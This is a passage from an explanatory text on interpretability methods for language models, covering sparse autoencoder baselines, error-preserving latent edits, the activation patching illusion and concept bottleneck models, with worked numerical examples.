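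The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reconstructs. The probing columns give the accuracy of classifiers that use one or five latents. The editing test replaces latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model then gives the country as Japan but still gives the language as French.

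| SAE | Explained variance | One latent | Five latents | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of latents had an average accuracy of 0.88 for the soft-frozen SAE and 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs on standard tests. But in their headline figures they report the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline came close on all of them. Across two language models, three layers and two types of SAE, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used three seeds, so the lack of a significant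 difference is weak evidence that two methods are equal.

The description scores were lower in one of the controls, with only about 30% of latents scoring above 0.7 when the encoder was frozen. The scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so it isn't surprising that they stayed high when the researchers constrained only the decoder.

The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random, because a direction can turn up to 37° from its starting value r. If f is a true feature perpendicular to r, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f is allowed and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has almost no chance of lying within any latent's permitted range, but this rules out only a close match. Still, when they raised the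 minimum similarity to r from 0.8 to 0.95, which limits the alignment with f to about 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the one-latent score from 0.66 to 0.64.

In the other two layers, every SAE, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on editing. The score is the average of how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would get (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The scores in those layers may be close only because none of the edits worked well.

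### Latents that can be changed without effect

Even a latent that passes these controls may have no influence on the model. Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on artificial languages, including arithmetic expressions with each operator written before its operands. To finish an expression, the model has to track how many operands are still missing. For example, after a two-operand operator and one digit, one operand is still missing.

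An SAE trained on the output of the first of the model's two blocks had a latent that was active exactly when one more expression was needed. The researchers fixed this latent at zero, at its largest observed absolute value, or at the negative of that value, and let the model finish sequences that needed 1, 2, 4 or 8 more expressions. The model still wrote the right number of expressions every time. In a model of simple English sentences, changing a latent for adjectives had essentially no effect on how often the model used each part of speech.

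The arithmetic model wrote valid expressions more than 99% of the time, so it presumably kept some kind of count. The edit replaced the whole output of the first block with the SAE's reconstruction, so the second block could receive information only through the code. Either other latents also carried the count, or the second block computed it from other information in the code. The experiment is evidence against this latent as an explanation, but it doesn't show that the model doesn't use a count.

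Menon and colleagues argue that SAE training should reward latents for affecting the output. In early tests on the same kind of artificial language, they added a loss based on the relationships between tokens in a sequence, and this often produced latents that affected the output.

### What reconstruction error hides

An SAE can explain most of the variance in activations and still miss what matters to the output. If activations have a variance of 99 along one direction and 1 along a perpendicular direction, an SAE that reconstructs only the first has an explained variance of 0.99, even if the model's output depends entirely on the second.

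An SAE can also reconstruct activations well using the wrong directions. Korznikov and colleagues generated synthetic activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but its directions closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, all four SAE designs tested explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

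Reconstruction error also distorts experiments that edit latents. Suppose an activation is (2, 1), where the first coordinate represents "dog" and the second "French". The SAE has one latent, for dogs, so its reconstruction is (2, 0) and the error is (0, 1). If a researcher switches off the latent and replaces the activation with the new reconstruction, the activation becomes (0, 0). This removes "French" as well as "dog", so she might wrongly conclude that the dog latent controls the language.

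An *error-preserving edit* avoids this by adding the error back. Let the original code be z and the edited code z′. The error is e = a − (Dz + c), so the edited activation is

a′ = Dz′ + c + e = a + D(z′ − z)

In the example, this gives (0, 1), which removes "dog" and keeps "French". If the researcher leaves the code unchanged, the activation stays the same. Running the model on the plain reconstruction, by contrast, can make its output worse before anyone edits a latent. Menon and colleagues found that their English model normally wrote valid sentences more than 99% of the time. With one common setup, that rate fell to 92% when the model used reconstructions from TopK SAEs and to 0.3% when it used those from SAEs with an L1 penalty, averaged over several sizes and levels of sparsity.

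If shrinkage has made a latent too small, keeping the error leaves part of the concept in place, so the experiment understates the concept's importance. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn that an error-preserving edit may create an activation that would never occur naturally. They recommend comparing the edit with others of the same size, replacing latents with values that occur on real inputs, and checking for effects on unrelated behaviour.

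### The patching illusion

An edit can have exactly the predicted effect and still give the wrong explanation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this for *activation patching*, which copies an activation, or part of one, from one run of the model into another. To patch only the part along a direction v of length one, from an activation a_A into an activation a_B, the researcher computes

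a_patched = a_B + (v·a_A − v·a_B)v

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first, x₁, is 1 if the text mentions a dog and −1 if it doesn't, but no later layer uses it. The output depends only on the second, x₂, which is normally 0 whether or not the text mentions one. If x₂ were 1, the model would write about dogs.

Take a text without a dog, with activation (−1, 0), and patch it from a text with a dog, with activation (1, 0), along v = (1, 1)/√2. The two projections are −0.71 and 0.71, which differ by √2, and √2 times v is (1, 1). The patched activation is

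(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The model now writes about dogs, but it never used this route before the edit, because x₂ is 0 on every ordinary text. The direction v combines a coordinate that tracks the concept with one that affects the output, and patching turns a difference in the first into a change in the second. This makes v look like the direction the model uses to represent dogs.

Neither coordinate produces the effect on its own. Patching along (1, 0) gives the activation (1, 0), which leaves x₂ at 0, and patching along (0, 1) changes nothing. Patching the whole activation also gives (1, 0) and doesn't change the output. When patching part of an activation changes the output but patching all of it doesn't, the researcher should suspect an illusion.

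A linear probe would mislead in a different way, by detecting dogs perfectly from x₁ even though the output doesn't depend on x₁. A search for the direction whose patch has the greatest effect would favour a mixture like v.

Makelov and colleagues found a real example in the indirect object task. They used labelled prompts and gradient descent to find a direction in one of GPT-2 Small's feed-forward layers. Patching along it seemed to change which name the model treated as coming first, although this layer had a negligible role in the earlier analysis of the task. Feed-forward layers are particularly prone to this because they have more neurons than outputs. In GPT-2 Small, each has 3,072 neurons and 768 outputs, so the neurons' activations can vary in at least 2,304 dimensions without affecting the layer's output.

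The two-coordinate example can be read another way. Let p = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and q = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Both track whether there is a dog, and x₂ = (p − q)/√2, so one could argue that the model uses both and that their effects normally cancel. Patching along v changes p but not q, so their effects no longer cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but consider it implausible as a general account, because their results suggest that such cancelling pairs would then exist in every feed-forward layer between two components that pass a feature along.

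They don't reject patching altogether. For the same task, they found another direction that represents the position of the names and confirmed its role with further experiments on the components that use it. They also argue that patching is less likely to produce illusions when it is applied to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

The illusion also affects work on editing facts. Makelov and colleagues show that some small changes to a model's weights are roughly equivalent to patching along a single direction. This may explain why earlier researchers could change a fact by editing a layer that didn't seem to store it.

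Steering raises a similar problem. Adding the direction of AlignSAE's birth-date slot can make GPT-2 answer with a date of birth, but GPT-2 may use another direction when it answers an ordinary question about a birth date. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat a successful edit as moderate evidence about a mechanism. For stronger evidence, they ask for inputs that change only the concept in question, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of alternative routes through the model. A successful edit may be enough for a researcher who only wants to control the answer.

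### Explaining a model and building one

A frozen model works without the probe or SAE that researchers attach to it, so they have to show that a feature corresponds to something the model was already using. Training a model that must compute its output from named concepts avoids this difficulty. In Koh and colleagues' x-ray model, for example, the severity grade can depend on the image only through the concept neurons.

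Yang and colleagues describe AlignSAE as a kind of concept bottleneck added after training, but GPT-2 still computes its answer from the original activation. The slots affect the answer only when a researcher makes an edit. Running the model on the SAE's reconstruction would route the answer through all the latents, including the slots, but it would also change the model and introduce whatever damage the reconstruction causes.

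In a bottleneck model, the uncertainty is about what a neuron means rather than whether the model uses it. If a "dog" neuron also encodes the dog's location, and the final layer uses that location to decide whether a picture was taken indoors, the neuron is part of the computation. But "the model used the presence of a dog" would be a false explanation of the answer, so a bottleneck model also needs tests for this kind of leakage.

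If a model has a side channel, its output may depend only partly on the concepts. Steerling-8B's exact sums show how much each concept contributes to a token's score, but the part of the score that doesn't come from the concepts still needs an explanation. The concepts' names are also only as reliable as the training that attached them.

A bottleneck also leaves the earlier part of the network unexplained. It can show that an x-ray received a high grade because the model predicted bone spurs, but not how the model recognised them in the image. To find that out, researchers must study the layers before the bottleneck, where they again have to find features that nobody built in.
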